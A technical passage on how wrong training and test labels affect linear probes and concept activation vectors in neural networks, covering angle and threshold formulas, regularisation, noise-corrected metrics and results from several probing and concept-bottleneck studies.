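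A researcher can estimate cos θ without knowing Δ by splitting the training set in two, computing a direction from each half and taking the square root of the cosine between the two directions. The estimate is for a direction computed from half the data. This check detects only random error. If the labels are wrong on the same kinds of input in both halves, the two directions can be nearly parallel even though both are wrong.

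### The cost in data

Since tan θ is proportional to 1/(κ√n), keeping the same angle takes 1/κ² times as many examples. In a balanced set, that factor is about 2.8 with 20% symmetric flips and 25 with 40%. The hallucination labels that Obeso and colleagues audited have a κ of about 0.51 at the 20% prevalence assumed earlier, so they require about 4 times as many examples.

The factor assumes that the clean and the noisy training sets have the same balance of recorded positives and negatives. For the rare concept in the earlier table, with 1% prevalence and κ ≈ 0.137, a balanced set would need about 53 times as many examples. But a researcher who uses all 10,000 labelled inputs has 575 recorded positives, whereas correct labels would have yielded only 100. The average of 575 activations is less noisy than the average of 100, which offsets part of the loss. Counted in labelled inputs, the cost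 is about 10 times:

π̃(1 − π̃) / (π(1 − π)(1 − ρ0 − ρ1)²)

Adding data to just one class can narrow the angle only so far. CAV builders often have many random negatives but few positives. Wenkmann and Garreau report an average of 50 examples per concept in Broden, a widely used set of concept images. With 50 correctly labelled positives, the activations in the example would give an angle of about 49° even with unlimited negatives, because adding negatives doesn't shrink the 1/n1 term.

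### Unequal variances

Real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others. The formula depends on Σ only through its trace, so spreading the same total variance unevenly doesn't change the typical angle, but it does make the angle vary more between samples. Suppose half of the total variance in the example is in a single dimension perpendicular to Δ. With clean labels, the angle is then about 20° if the error in that dimension is near zero, and about 39° if the error is two standard deviations from zero.

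Unequal variances also change the accuracy at a given angle. Let a tenth of the dimensions have variance 9.1 and the rest 0.1, so the average is still 1, and let Δ lie along a dimension with variance 1. The three angles stay at 27°, 40° and 68°, but the accuracies fall to 98.8%, 94% and 71% because the random vector e is largest in the noisiest dimensions, which then add their noise to every score.

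LDA avoids this by giving noisy dimensions less weight. If the researcher knows Σ, perhaps from a large pool of unlabelled activations, LDA on the same clean labels classifies 99.98% of examples correctly. It can be the better detector even though its direction is further from the true one, at 57° compared with 27° for the difference of means. Dividing by the variances magnifies the random error in the low-variance dimensions, which rotates the vector a lot but barely affects the scores.

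Ying and colleagues propose a cosine that allows for this. For two probe directions u and v, it is

uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu · vᵀMv)

where M is the covariance of the test activations. They trained logistic probes on 24 datasets, tested them on other datasets from the same domain, and compared each with a reference probe trained on the test dataset. The ordinary cosine with the reference explained between 6% and 72% of the variation in AUC, depending on the model, layer and domain. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% in every condition. When they used the difference of means as the reference, however, the figure in their main experiment dropped from 98% to 79%.

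They did not corrupt any labels, but the weighted cosine should work for comparing clean and noisy probes as detectors. The ordinary angle remains relevant for steering, which adds the vector to the activations.

### When dimensions outnumber examples

With enough dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels, including wrong ones. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) discusses the classic thresholds. If each label is a coin toss, a hyperplane can typically separate the two classes as long as there are fewer than twice as many examples as dimensions. Least squares can match every label exactly when there are no more examples than dimensions. These thresholds don't depend on the shape of the data, provided the activations vary in every dimension. The first threshold is about 8,000 examples for 4,096 dimensions and about 200,000 for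 the 100,352 numbers in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, while most CAVs use a few hundred examples.

Wrong labels are easy to fit in the worked example because the class means lie only 4 units on either side of their midpoint, while each activation has a random part about 64 units long that points in a different direction for every example. The fit can put a mislabelled positive on the negative side by subtracting a little of that example's random part from the weight vector, which barely affects the scores of the other examples. With 200 wrong labels among 1,000, however, these small changes to the weight vector add up to a long vector unrelated to the concept.

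Logistic regression without a penalty does this. The comparison below uses the original example, with variance 1 in every dimension. The logistic figures come from the large-sample theory for this ratio of examples to dimensions.

| Labels flipped | Difference of means | Logistic regression, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27° (99.98% correct) | 35° (99.95%) |
| 20% | 40° (99.9%) | 76° (84%) |
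| 40% | 68° (93%) | 86° (62%) |

Both methods use the same labels, and with unlimited data both would find Δ. When 20% of the labels are flipped, the logistic probe fits all 1,000 training labels, including the 200 wrong ones. Its training accuracy is therefore 100%, even though it misclassifies about one in six new examples.

The problem persists after examples begin to outnumber dimensions. Gerace and colleagues show that, when labels are assigned by coin toss, unpenalised least squares still reduces training loss by a fraction equal to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. With four examples per dimension, the fit explains a quarter of the variation in the training labels, even though they contain no information.

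Wang and Zhang measured the effect at about that ratio in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026). They trained logistic probes on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, using the frozen features of three image classifiers. For EfficientNet-B0, which has 1,280 features, accuracy on correct test labels fell from 88.8% with clean training labels to 68.3% with 20% of them wrong and 49.0% with 40% wrong. For ResNet-18, which has 512 features, accuracy fell less, from 82.6% with clean labels to 64.0% with 40% wrong.

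These probes had a penalty, but only at the software's default strength. The 40% noise was also milder than it would be in a yes-or-no task, because the wrong labels were spread across nine other classes, leaving the correct class by far the most common label for its images. The factor corresponding to κ is 1 − 0.4 × 10/9 ≈ 0.56, compared with 0.2 for two equal classes.

Wang and Zhang then restricted the probe to the directions in which the features vary most. The first 40 of these directions contained at least 98.5% of the differences between class averages. With 40% wrong labels, a probe on roughly the first 60 directions of EfficientNet-B0 reached 85.0% accuracy, 36 points more than the probe on all 1,280. Random projections to the same number of dimensions recovered less of the lost accuracy. Wang and Zhang conclude that the full probe had fit wrong labels using low-variance directions,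 which carry little information about the classes. With clean labels, the restriction improved accuracy almost not at all. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it did not help with 20% wrong labels and added less than 2 points with 40%.

### The ridge penalty and early stopping

A ridge penalty discourages this kind of fitting because matching each example's label individually takes a long weight vector, with especially large weights along low-variance directions. In the worked example with 20% flips, least squares with a vanishing penalty fits every label and ends up 76° from Δ, like logistic regression. The angle falls to 57° at λ = 10,000 and 43° at λ = 100,000, and then approaches the 40° of the difference of means. A penalty can't reduce the angle below 40° here, because the remaining error comes from the limited sample and the smaller κ.

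The strongest penalty is best in this example only because every dimension has the same variance. Mai and Liao analysed the general case for two Gaussian classes with correct labels. When an unpenalised solution exists, it points along the LDA direction on average, and all of its error is random. The penalty reduces the random error but also pulls the average solution away from the LDA direction, so an intermediate λ is best. They also proved that least squares with the best λ has the lowest error rate of all the smooth convex losses they studied, including logistic loss.

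Tuning the penalty was also the best remedy in Wang and Zhang's experiment. They set aside 1,000 correctly labelled images to choose its strength and trained on the other 4,000. With 40% of the training labels wrong, the accuracy of the EfficientNet-B0 probe on all 1,280 features rose from 50.2% with the default penalty to 85.9% with the tuned one. For all three networks, tuning worked slightly better than restricting the probe to the leading directions. So most of the damage in this experiment came from a penalty that was too weak for the noise. Tuning it required a clean validation set, which many probing projects don't have.

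Early stopping works in much the same way. If gradient descent on the logistic loss starts from zero weights, every example has a predicted probability of one half, so all examples influence the first step equally. With equal numbers of recorded positives and negatives, that step points exactly along the difference of means. In the worked example with 20% flips, the angle therefore starts at 40° and reaches 76° if training runs long enough.

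*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) explains this change during training. At first, the correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient, and the classifier predicts the true labels even for mislabelled examples. As it becomes confident on the correctly labelled examples, they contribute less to the gradient, the mislabelled examples come to dominate, and the classifier eventually memorises all the wrong labels. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) describes a simulation with 500 examples in 500 dimensions, where the labels were random draws from known probabilities. A logistic model's estimates of those probabilities first improved, then got worse as it memorised the labels.

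*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) makes the similarity between early stopping and a ridge penalty precise by bounding the angle between their solutions. It also shows that early-stopped gradient descent needs polynomially many examples to get close to the best possible error rate, whereas any method that fits every training label can need exponentially many. The paper assumes that labels are drawn at random from a logistic model, so wrong labels are common near the boundary and rare far from it. Its analysis doesn't cover uniform label flips, which are as likely far from the boundary as near it.

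### How much measured directions vary

CAVs vary considerably even when nobody has corrupted the labels. Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (*Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, 2024) trained CAVs for sport, fruit and motor vehicles on four image and text models, using ten different sets of random negatives. The average cosine between CAVs for the same concept ranged from 0.59 to 0.86, or angles of roughly 54° to 31°. The researchers regard this as high agreement, but all ten CAVs shared the same pool of positives, so fresh positives would probably have lowered the cosines further.

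They also trained CAVs for the same concept on two different image collections. For one pretrained image model, the cosines between the two collections' CAVs were only 0.15 to 0.35, although the CAVs from one collection classified 65–85% of the other collection's images correctly in the later layers. Differences between the collections probably explain much of the difference in direction, so sampling error is not the only cause, but here too CAVs with usable accuracy pointed in very different directions.

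Wenkmann and Garreau studied the effect of sample size more systematically. They kept the concept examples fixed and drew between 10 and 300 random negatives, computing 50 CAVs at each size and repeating the procedure ten times. The experiments covered images, tables, text and combined image–text models. They measured variability as the sum of the variances of the CAV's coordinates. They proved that, for logistic regression with a ridge penalty, this sum falls in proportion to 1/N as the number of negatives N grows, and they reported roughly that pattern in all four kinds of data.

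The pattern is clearest for the difference of means. For one layer of ResNet-50, the fitted curve for variability drops from about 0.25 at 30 negatives to 0.035 at 300, a factor of 7, where a pure 1/N law would give 10. The logistic curve drops by a factor of less than 3, from 0.36 to 0.13. With the hinge loss, the default in the original TCAV software, variability falls only from 0.59 to 0.50, which "roughly 1/N" describes poorly. The proofs are for the limit of large N, and 300 negatives may be too few to approach it in a layer with so many dimensions. The hinge-loss classifier is also trained by stochastic gradient descent, whose randomness could add variation that more negatives don't remove.

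TCAV scores are another exception, because in most settings their variance levelled off even while the CAVs became more stable. The score counts how many inputs have a positive sensitivity to the concept, so a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of a sensitivity close to zero and change the count. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many negatives as possible to get a stable direction, and averaging over several smaller runs to get a stable TCAV score.

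Their measure can mislead when labels are wrong, because label errors shorten the weight vector that least squares finds, and a shorter vector can have a smaller variance while pointing in a less reliable direction. Comparing noise levels therefore requires dividing the variance by the vector's squared length, as the angle formula does.

No published experiment appears to flip concept labels at several rates and report the cosine between the clean and noisy directions for several types of probe. Wang and Zhang flipped labels but measured accuracy. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) tests networks that predict a set of human concepts before their final answer, with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped, but it reports task accuracy and concept AUC, not directions. The missing experiment would take little compute, because the activations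 need computing only once. A researcher could flip labels in a carefully checked dataset, refit each probe many times, and compare the measured angles with the formula.

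## Probe accuracy when training or test labels are wrong

A linear probe classifies inputs using a direction and a threshold. When errors in the training labels are random within each class, they often leave the direction unchanged in large samples, but they can move the threshold and make the probe less accurate. Errors in the test labels change the probe's measured accuracy but not the probe, and sometimes the change is large enough that the worse of two probes scores higher.

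### How training errors move the threshold

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, derived how wrong training labels affect LDA for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, symmetric noise and unlimited data. The boundary stays parallel to the correct one but is usually in the wrong place. It is in the right place when the classes are equally common, as Lachenbruch had already shown in 1966. If one class is more common, there is exactly one distance between the classes for each flip rate at which LDA puts the boundary in the right place. At any other distance LDA is inconsistent, meaning that its error rate stays above the best possible one however many training examples it gets.

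In one dimension, LDA puts the threshold at

(μ1 + μ0)/2 + σ²/(μ1 − μ0) · log((1 − π)/π)

where σ² is the variance within each class. The first term is the midpoint between the class means. The second moves the threshold towards the rarer class, because an ambiguous input probably belongs to the more common one.

Suppose the positives have mean 1, the negatives have mean −1, both have variance 1, and a fifth of the inputs are positive. With correct labels, the threshold is 0.69 and the probe gets 11.2% of inputs wrong. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, half of the recorded positives are truly negative. Their mean drops to 0, while the mean of the recorded negatives rises only to −0.88, so the midpoint falls to −0.44. The second term of the threshold rises, because the gap between the means shrinks from 2 to 0.88 and the average variance within the recorded classes grows to 1.47.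 Together, these changes outweigh the effect of recorded prevalence rising to 32%.

The comparison below adds a harder case, with 10% positives and 30% flips, which Cannings and colleagues used in a simulation.

| | 20% positive, clean | 20% positive, 20% flipped | 10% positive, clean | 10% positive, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0 | −0.44 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Shift for class frequency | 0.69 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 2.76 |
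| Threshold | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.10 | 2.0 |
| Error rate | 11.2% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| Positives detected | 62% | 57% | 46% | 16% |

At 20% positive, the two changes nearly cancel, so the error rate barely rises. They would cancel exactly if the class means were about 4.06 apart. In the harder case, the probe misses most of the positives it would have caught with clean labels. The error rate understates this damage because positives are rare: a probe that never detects anything would be wrong only 10% of the time. In the simulation, the gap between LDA and the best possible classifier persisted as the training set grew.

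Nearest-neighbour voting and an SVM with a curved boundary, which are both more flexible, come close to the best possible error rate in the same setting if they have enough data. Under symmetric noise, the recorded label is more likely to be positive than negative exactly where the true label is, so a method that can learn any probability curve finds the correct boundary.

Logistic regression can fit only logistic curves, so its link is misspecified here, as described earlier. In the example with 20% flips, the best-fitting logistic curve crosses one half at about 0.85 instead of 0.69, which gives an error rate of 11.4%. A logistic probe can therefore also have the wrong threshold, even with unlimited data and a correct direction.

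Wrong training labels can occasionally improve accuracy. Cannings and colleagues proved this for nearest-neighbour voting when errors near the boundary follow a particular pattern. The true label of an ambiguous input is partly random, so a labeller who tends to pick the more likely class produces labels that are sometimes wrong but less random. Symmetric flips at rate ρ don't have this benefit and multiply the leading variance term in the method's excess error by 1/(1 − 2ρ)². They increase the number of examples needed for an accurate difference of means by the same factor.

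### Balanced training sets

Training on equal numbers of recorded positives and negatives removes the second term of the LDA threshold. The midpoint can still be wrong. On recorded labels, it lies at

μ0 + ½(1 − α + β)Δ

which is halfway between the true class means only if α = β. For the concept with 1% prevalence in the earlier table, α was 0.86 and β was 0.002, so the threshold lies only 7% of the way from the negative mean to the positive one. If the class means are 8 standard deviations apart and the direction is perfect, this threshold flags 29% of the true negatives. The correct midpoint would flag about one in 30,000.

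Logistic regression has much the same problem. In that balanced set, 46% of the truly negative examples are labeled positive, so even an obvious negative gets a predicted probability just below one half.

The AUC of the perfect direction would be close to 1 in either case, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks inputs. A high AUC with poor accuracy therefore suggests that the threshold is wrong. A researcher can choose a new one using a small set of gold labels, without retraining the probe.

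### Correcting the probabilities

If the flip rates are known, the researcher can instead correct the probe's output. Solving the relation used earlier for least squares, P(ỹ = 1 | x) = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) P(y = 1 | x), for the true probability gives

P(y = 1 | x) = (P(ỹ = 1 | x) − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

With ρ1 = 0.20 and ρ0 = 0.05, the formula maps the limits of 0.80 and 0.05 back to 1 and 0. An output above 0.80 would imply a true probability above 1, so either the assumed flip rates or the probe's probabilities are wrong.

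To make as few errors as possible on the true labels, the probe should answer "yes" when the true probability is above one half. On its own output, that corresponds to a threshold of

(1 + ρ0 − ρ1)/2

Menon and colleagues give this formula and credit it to Natarajan and others (2013). With the same flip rates, it gives a threshold of 0.425. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 would reject every input whose true probability is between 0.5 and 0.6. If the two flip rates are equal, the corrected threshold is 0.5 whatever the rates are. The audited hallucination labels have nearly equal flip rates, about 0.19 and 0.16, so their corrected threshold is 0.485.

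These formulas use the flip rates of the training set, which can be very different from those of the labelling process if someone has balanced the data. In the balanced set above, ρ0 is 0.46 and ρ1 is 0.015, although the labelling process has rates of 0.05 and 0.20. The corrected threshold is then 0.72, which minimises errors when 7% of examples are truly positive, as in the balanced set.

### Accuracy on wrong test labels

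Under symmetric noise, a correct answer counts as correct when the test label is right, and a wrong answer counts as correct when the label is wrong too. So the measured accuracy is

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × true accuracy

A probe with a true accuracy of 95% would score 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 86% on test labels that are 10% wrong, and a perfect probe would score 90%. Cannings and colleagues give the equivalent formula for error rates, which holds for any classifier and any data distribution.

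Reversing the calculation recovers the true accuracy but requires a good estimate of ρ. For a measured 86%, the true accuracy is 92.9% if ρ = 0.08 and 97.4% if ρ = 0.12. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 test labels, the standard error of the corrected figure is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if the labels were correct. Matching the precision of 1,000 correct labels would take about 4,000 noisy ones.

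Symmetric noise pulls all accuracies towards 50% by the same factor, so on average the better of two probes still scores higher. That is not guaranteed if the flip rates differ between classes. In the next example, the classes are equally common, ρ1 is 0.20 and ρ0 is 0.05.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives classified correctly | 98% | 80% |
| True negatives classified correctly | 84% | 98% |
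| True accuracy | 91% | 89% |
| Measured accuracy | 79.7% | 80.6% |
| Measured balanced accuracy | 81.5% | 79.9% |

Probe A is better, but probe B has the higher measured accuracy. A's advantage is on the true positives, where the test labels are less reliable, so measured accuracy understates it. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on recorded positives and recorded negatives, correctly ranks A above B.

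### Why balanced error and AUC preserve the ranking

Let H be the share of true positives that a probe flags, and F the share of true negatives that it flags. On the recorded labels, the two shares are

H̃ = (1 − α)H + αF

F̃ = βH + (1 − β)F

and subtracting gives

H̃ − F̃ = κ(H − F)

This is the calculation for the difference of means again, with the probe's yes-or-no answer in place of the activation. Balanced error is the average of the two classes' error rates, (1 − H + F)/2, so

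measured balanced error = κ × true balanced error + (1 − κ)/2

As long as κ is positive, a lower true balanced error always means a lower expected measured one.

The same holds for AUC, which compares random pairs of one positive and one negative. On recorded labels, both members of the pair are what their labels say with probability (1 − α)(1 − β), and the true positive then scores higher at the true AUC rate. Both labels are wrong with probability αβ, which reverses the comparison. In all other pairs, both members belong to the same true class, so either is equally likely to score higher. Adding these up gives

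measured AUC = κ × true AUC + (1 − κ)/2

A probe with a true AUC of 0.98 has a measured AUC of 0.86 for the common concept in the earlier table (κ = 0.75). For the rare concept (κ = 0.14), its measured AUC is only 0.57, although 95% of the test labels are correct. Even a perfect probe would score only slightly higher. A researcher who saw 0.57 might well conclude that the network doesn't represent the concept.

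Menon and colleagues also proved that, among weighted sums of the two classes' error rates, only balanced error and its multiples keep a straight-line relation to their true values for every combination of α, β and recorded prevalence. To minimise balanced error, the probe should answer "yes" when its estimated probability of a positive recorded label is above the share of recorded positives. This threshold doesn't require the flip rates, but it assumes that the estimated probabilities are accurate. For logistic regression, the misspecified link can make them inaccurate.

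Precision, recall and F1 can be badly misleading when test labels are wrong. Among the 10,000 inputs in the earlier table, a perfect probe for the rare concept would flag only the 100 inputs that actually contain it. Of those, 80 are labeled positive, so the probe's measured precision is 80%. But 575 inputs are labeled positive in total, so its measured recall is 14% and its F1 score is 24%.

If α and β are known, the true rates follow from the measured ones:

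H = ((1 − β)H̃ − αF̃)/κ

F = ((1 − α)F̃ − βH̃)/κ

The second formula is especially important for detectors that must rarely raise a false alarm, because positives mislabeled as negative count as false alarms when the detector flags them.

These relations hold only if the test-label errors are random within each true class. If the same keyword rule labelled the training and test sets, a probe could learn the rule's mistakes and score higher on the recorded labels than on the true ones.

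Wang and Zhang tuned the ridge penalty on 1,000 correctly labelled images. If label errors are random, the AUC relation implies that a noisy validation set would on average rank the penalties in the same order, so it could be used instead. It would have to be larger, because the differences in AUC between penalties shrink by a factor of κ while the sampling error does not.

### Label noise across 113 probing tasks

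Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest label-noise experiment on language-model probes among the studies discussed here. They tested whether sparse autoencoders make probes more robust. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Many of these features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts, such as mentions of living rooms. A probe restricted to a few such features might be less able to fit wrong labels.

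For each of the 113 tasks, they trained two probes on up to 1,024 activations from layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B. One was logistic regression with a ridge penalty on the raw activations. The other was logistic regression on the 128 of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features whose averages differed most between the recorded positives and negatives. They measured AUC on the unaltered test labels at each of the eleven noise levels, from 0 to 50%. The 50% level is a control, because a probe has nothing to learn when half the labels are wrong.

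On average across the tasks, the autoencoder probe was no better than ordinary logistic regression at any noise level. It had the higher AUC in many individual cases, but it tended to perform poorly as the noise increased. The researchers also found no advantage on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. They show the AUCs in charts without stating an average for each noise level, so the experiment is better for comparing the two probes than for estimating precisely how much each flip rate reduces accuracy. Because the experiment uses AUC, it also can't detect errors in the threshold.

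In their other experiments, the researchers used validation AUC to choose among several methods. They dropped this step for label noise, arguing that corrupted validation labels would make the choice arbitrary. With random flips, the better method still scores higher on average, but the choice becomes unreliable. With 40% flips in a balanced set, a true AUC difference of 0.05 shrinks to 0.01, while the sampling error with about 200 validation examples is around 0.04.

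Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, did find an advantage for sparse autoencoders in image classification. They trained linear probes on frozen features and replaced some labels with a random other class. On ImageNet-100, a set of photos in 100 classes, autoencoder features improved accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points with 30% wrong labels but by 11.2 points with 90%. Yes-or-no labels have no equivalent of the 90% setting, because flipping 90% of them mostly reverses them, whereas with 100 classes the correct class still gets 10% of the labels and each wrong class gets about 0.9%. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

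### Disputed labels in CoLA

Kantamneni and colleagues didn't flip any test labels in these 113 tasks, but some of those labels may still be wrong. They found evidence that many of the original labels are wrong in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not.

The researchers noticed the problem through a single autoencoder feature that responds to ungrammatical text. Some of the sentences that activated it most strongly were labeled "grammatical", including "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco". An ordinary logistic probe trained on the CoLA labels revealed similar cases. To estimate how common such cases were, the researchers asked three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B) to judge 1,000 random sentences. The majority vote differed from the CoLA label for 25% of them.

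If the vote were always right and the errors fell at random, a perfect probe would score 75% on the original labels. Flipping 20% of those labels would raise the share of wrong labels from 25% to 35%.

But the vote isn't always right. The researchers list "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" as mislabelled, although it is unusual but good English. They also cite an earlier check by Warstadt and others (2019), in which a panel of native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels. If the two samples are comparable, the models' vote must differ from the panel's on at least 12% of sentences. The three models may make the same mistakes, which a majority vote wouldn't remove. The 25% is better read as the share of labels the vote disputes than as the share that are wrong, and it doesn't show how the disputed labels divide between the two classes.

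The researchers then used the vote as new test labels for classifiers trained on the original ones. Overall, the single feature, a probe on 128 features and ordinary logistic regression all had about the same accuracy. On the disputed sentences, the single feature did best and logistic regression worst. The "correct" answer on those sentences is by construction the opposite of the CoLA label, so any classifier that reproduces CoLA labels less faithfully will do better on them, and random guessing would get half of them right. The result therefore doesn't show that the single feature is more robust. Since the overall accuracies are about equal, the single feature must also have done worse than logistic regression on the undisputed sentences.

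### When wrong labels also train the network

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts, such as "orange beak" and "grey back", and then uses them to predict the final answer, such as a bird's species. Unlike a linear probe, it uses the concept labels to train the network that processes the image, so wrong labels can change the internal representation.

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Park, Mun and colleagues measured the effect of label errors using two image collections. CUB has 200 bird species and 112 concepts, and AwA2 has 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network to predict the concepts and trained a linear layer to predict the species or animal. With 30% label noise, the accuracy of the species or animal predictions fell from 86.5% to 77.1% on AwA2 and from 74.3% to 23.3% on CUB. Errors in the concept labels alone lowered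 accuracy almost as much as errors in both the concept and species labels.

These figures are for the final answer, not for the concepts. The CUB results show how different the two can be:

| Noise | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
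| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

When concept accuracy falls from 96.5% to 89.1%, the average number of wrong concepts per bird rises from about 4 to 12. Many species differ in only a few features, so this is enough to mistake one for another. A linear probe for one concept has no later stage in which such errors can add up.

For the last column, the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the correct ones at test time. With 30% noise, the final layer then identified 89.4% of the birds, so it had learned fairly well which features belong to which species. Most of the loss in accuracy came from wrong concept predictions. Training the final layer on the predicted concepts instead of the recorded labels raised accuracy from 23.3% to 47.0% with the same concept predictor. The predictions must therefore contain partly consistent errors that a linear layer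 can learn to correct for.

Moving the decision threshold may be one way that wrong labels lower accuracy. Park and colleagues found that noise hurt a minority of concepts far more than the rest. With 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on these concepts and 98.6% on the others. Loss of information alone would normally push accuracy towards 50%, not below it. A network that had learned to answer "absent" by default would produce this pattern, because it would be wrong about the features that a species does have. Park and colleagues didn't report concept AUCs, which could distinguish a moved threshold from lost information.

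The network's internal representation also became worse at grouping images by their true concepts, with a score for this grouping falling from 84.3% with clean labels to 58.4% with 40% noise.

Consistent errors reduced species accuracy much less than random ones. In another experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT list the concepts for each CUB species. They report that its labels matched the human ones only 21.8% of the time, yet a model trained on them still identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% for the human labels. All pictures of a species got the same list, so the final layer could identify the species from its list even if many of the listed features were wrong. Species accuracy can therefore stay high even when the predicted concepts don't correspond to their names.

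Probes on frozen networks can be much more stable. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, fell only from 54.6% to 52.1% with 30% wrong labels. Noise spread over 99 wrong classes is milder than yes-or-no flips, though, so the comparison with CUB isn't fair. Freezing the network doesn't guarantee a stable probe, as Wang and Zhang's experiments showed, but it leaves the activations intact, so refitting the probe with a better penalty can recover much of the lost accuracy. In a bottleneck model, recovering it may require retraining the whole network.

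## Errors that depend on the input and rotate the direction

Labellers tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of input, not at random within each class. A linear probe can learn whatever those inputs have in common along with the concept. The direction then rotates towards or away from that shared feature, and collecting more examples doesn't correct this.

### Splitting the label into truth and error

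The recorded label can be written as ỹ = y + e, where e is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct label. Covariances add, so

Cov(h, ỹ) = Cov(h, y) + Cov(h, e)

The difference of means on the recorded labels is this vector divided by π̃(1 − π̃), so the two have the same direction. The first term points along Δ. If the errors depend only on the true class, the second term is −(ρ0 + ρ1) Cov(h, y), which points opposite to Δ and only shortens the sum. If the errors also depend on another feature that the network represents, the second term usually has a component perpendicular to Δ, which rotates the sum away from Δ.

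For least squares, with or without a ridge penalty, multiplying both sides by (Cov(h) + λI)⁻¹ gives

w̃ = w + w_e

where w is the probe that correct labels would give and w_e is the probe that best predicts the labeller's signed mistakes from the activations. Training on the recorded labels amounts to training both probes and adding them together. Neither formula involves the number of examples.

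### A labeller who relies on a cue

Suppose a labeller tags customer reviews as complaints or non-complaints, and sometimes mistakes a non-complaint for a complaint because it mentions a refund. Half of the reviews are complaints and half mention a refund, independently of each other. The network represents the two features along orthogonal vectors u and v of equal length. Out of 1,000 reviews, 250 are non-complaints that mention a refund, and the labeller wrongly tags 40% of these, or 100 reviews, as complaints. Every other label is correct.

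The recorded complaints now number 600, of which 500 are real and 350 mention a refund. The 400 recorded non-complaints are all genuine, and 150 of them mention a refund. The two groups therefore differ by 83.3 percentage points in how many are complaints and by 20.8 points (58.3% against 37.5%) in how many mention a refund. The difference of means is

0.833u + 0.208v

which is 14° away from u. If the labeller had instead mistagged 100 of the 500 non-complaints at random, about 50 of them would have mentioned a refund. Refunds would then be equally common in both recorded groups, and the direction would be 0.833u, with no turn at all. In both cases 10% of the labels are wrong, α is 0.17 and β is 0.

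If the labeller wrongly tags a share q of the non-complaints that mention a refund as complaints, the direction turns toward v by an angle whose tangent is q/(2 − q). The angle is 6° when q is 20% and 45° when the labeller mistags all of them. If the labeller instead misses 40% of the complaints that mention a refund, the direction turns 14° away from v.

The direction turns much further when the concept is rare. If only 10% of reviews are complaints and the labeller makes the same kind of error, 18% of all reviews mention a refund and are wrongly labelled as complaints. The direction then turns by 51°, which leaves it closer to a refund direction than to a complaint direction.

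The least-squares direction also turns by 14° in the original example if the background noise is the same along u and v. It turns further if the cue is less noisy than the concept. If both vectors are 3 units long and the noise variance is 4 along u and 1 along v, it turns by 26°.

In a small training set, sampling error can hide the rotation. The comparison below uses the 4,096-dimensional activations from the earlier worked example, with variance 1 in every dimension and both u and v 8 units long.

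| Recorded examples per class | Angle from u, errors at random | Angle from u, errors on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 31° | 33° |
| 10,000 | 8° | 16° |
| Unlimited | 0° | 14° |

With 500 examples per class, the two kinds of error look almost the same, so a researcher running an experiment of that size could easily conclude that the pattern of errors doesn't matter. The direction rotates in a similar way when examples collected to show one behaviour also tend to show another, which is a particular problem for steering.

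### Test labels with the same errors

If the same labeller also labels the test set, the rotated probe can score higher than the correct one. In the next comparison, u and v have length 3, the noise has variance 1 in every direction, and the classes are equally common.

| Test labels | AUC, correct direction | AUC, direction turned by 14° |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same number of errors, at random | 0.90 | 0.89 |
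| Errors on non-complaints that mention a refund | 0.90 | 0.92 |

By the earlier AUC formula, random test errors lower both probes' AUCs but keep them in the right order. The labeller's own errors reverse the order because the turned probe gives higher scores to non-complaints that mention a refund. The labeller tends to tag these as complaints, so the probe partly predicts the labeller's mistakes. A researcher who compared the two probes on this test set would pick the wrong one and would need trusted labels to detect the problem.

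### When input-dependent errors are harmless

The rotation depends on the sign of each error, so misses and false alarms can cancel. Suppose that, among reviews mentioning a refund, the labeller mislabels 40% of the complaints and 40% of the non-complaints. If half of the reviews are complaints, there are as many misses as false alarms, so refunds stay equally common in both labelled groups and the direction doesn't rotate.

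Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, analysed this kind of noise, where the flip rate f(x) varies between inputs but is the same for both true classes and always below one half. Their formula for the recorded probabilities can be rearranged as

P(ỹ = 1 | x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) · (P(y = 1 | x) − ½)

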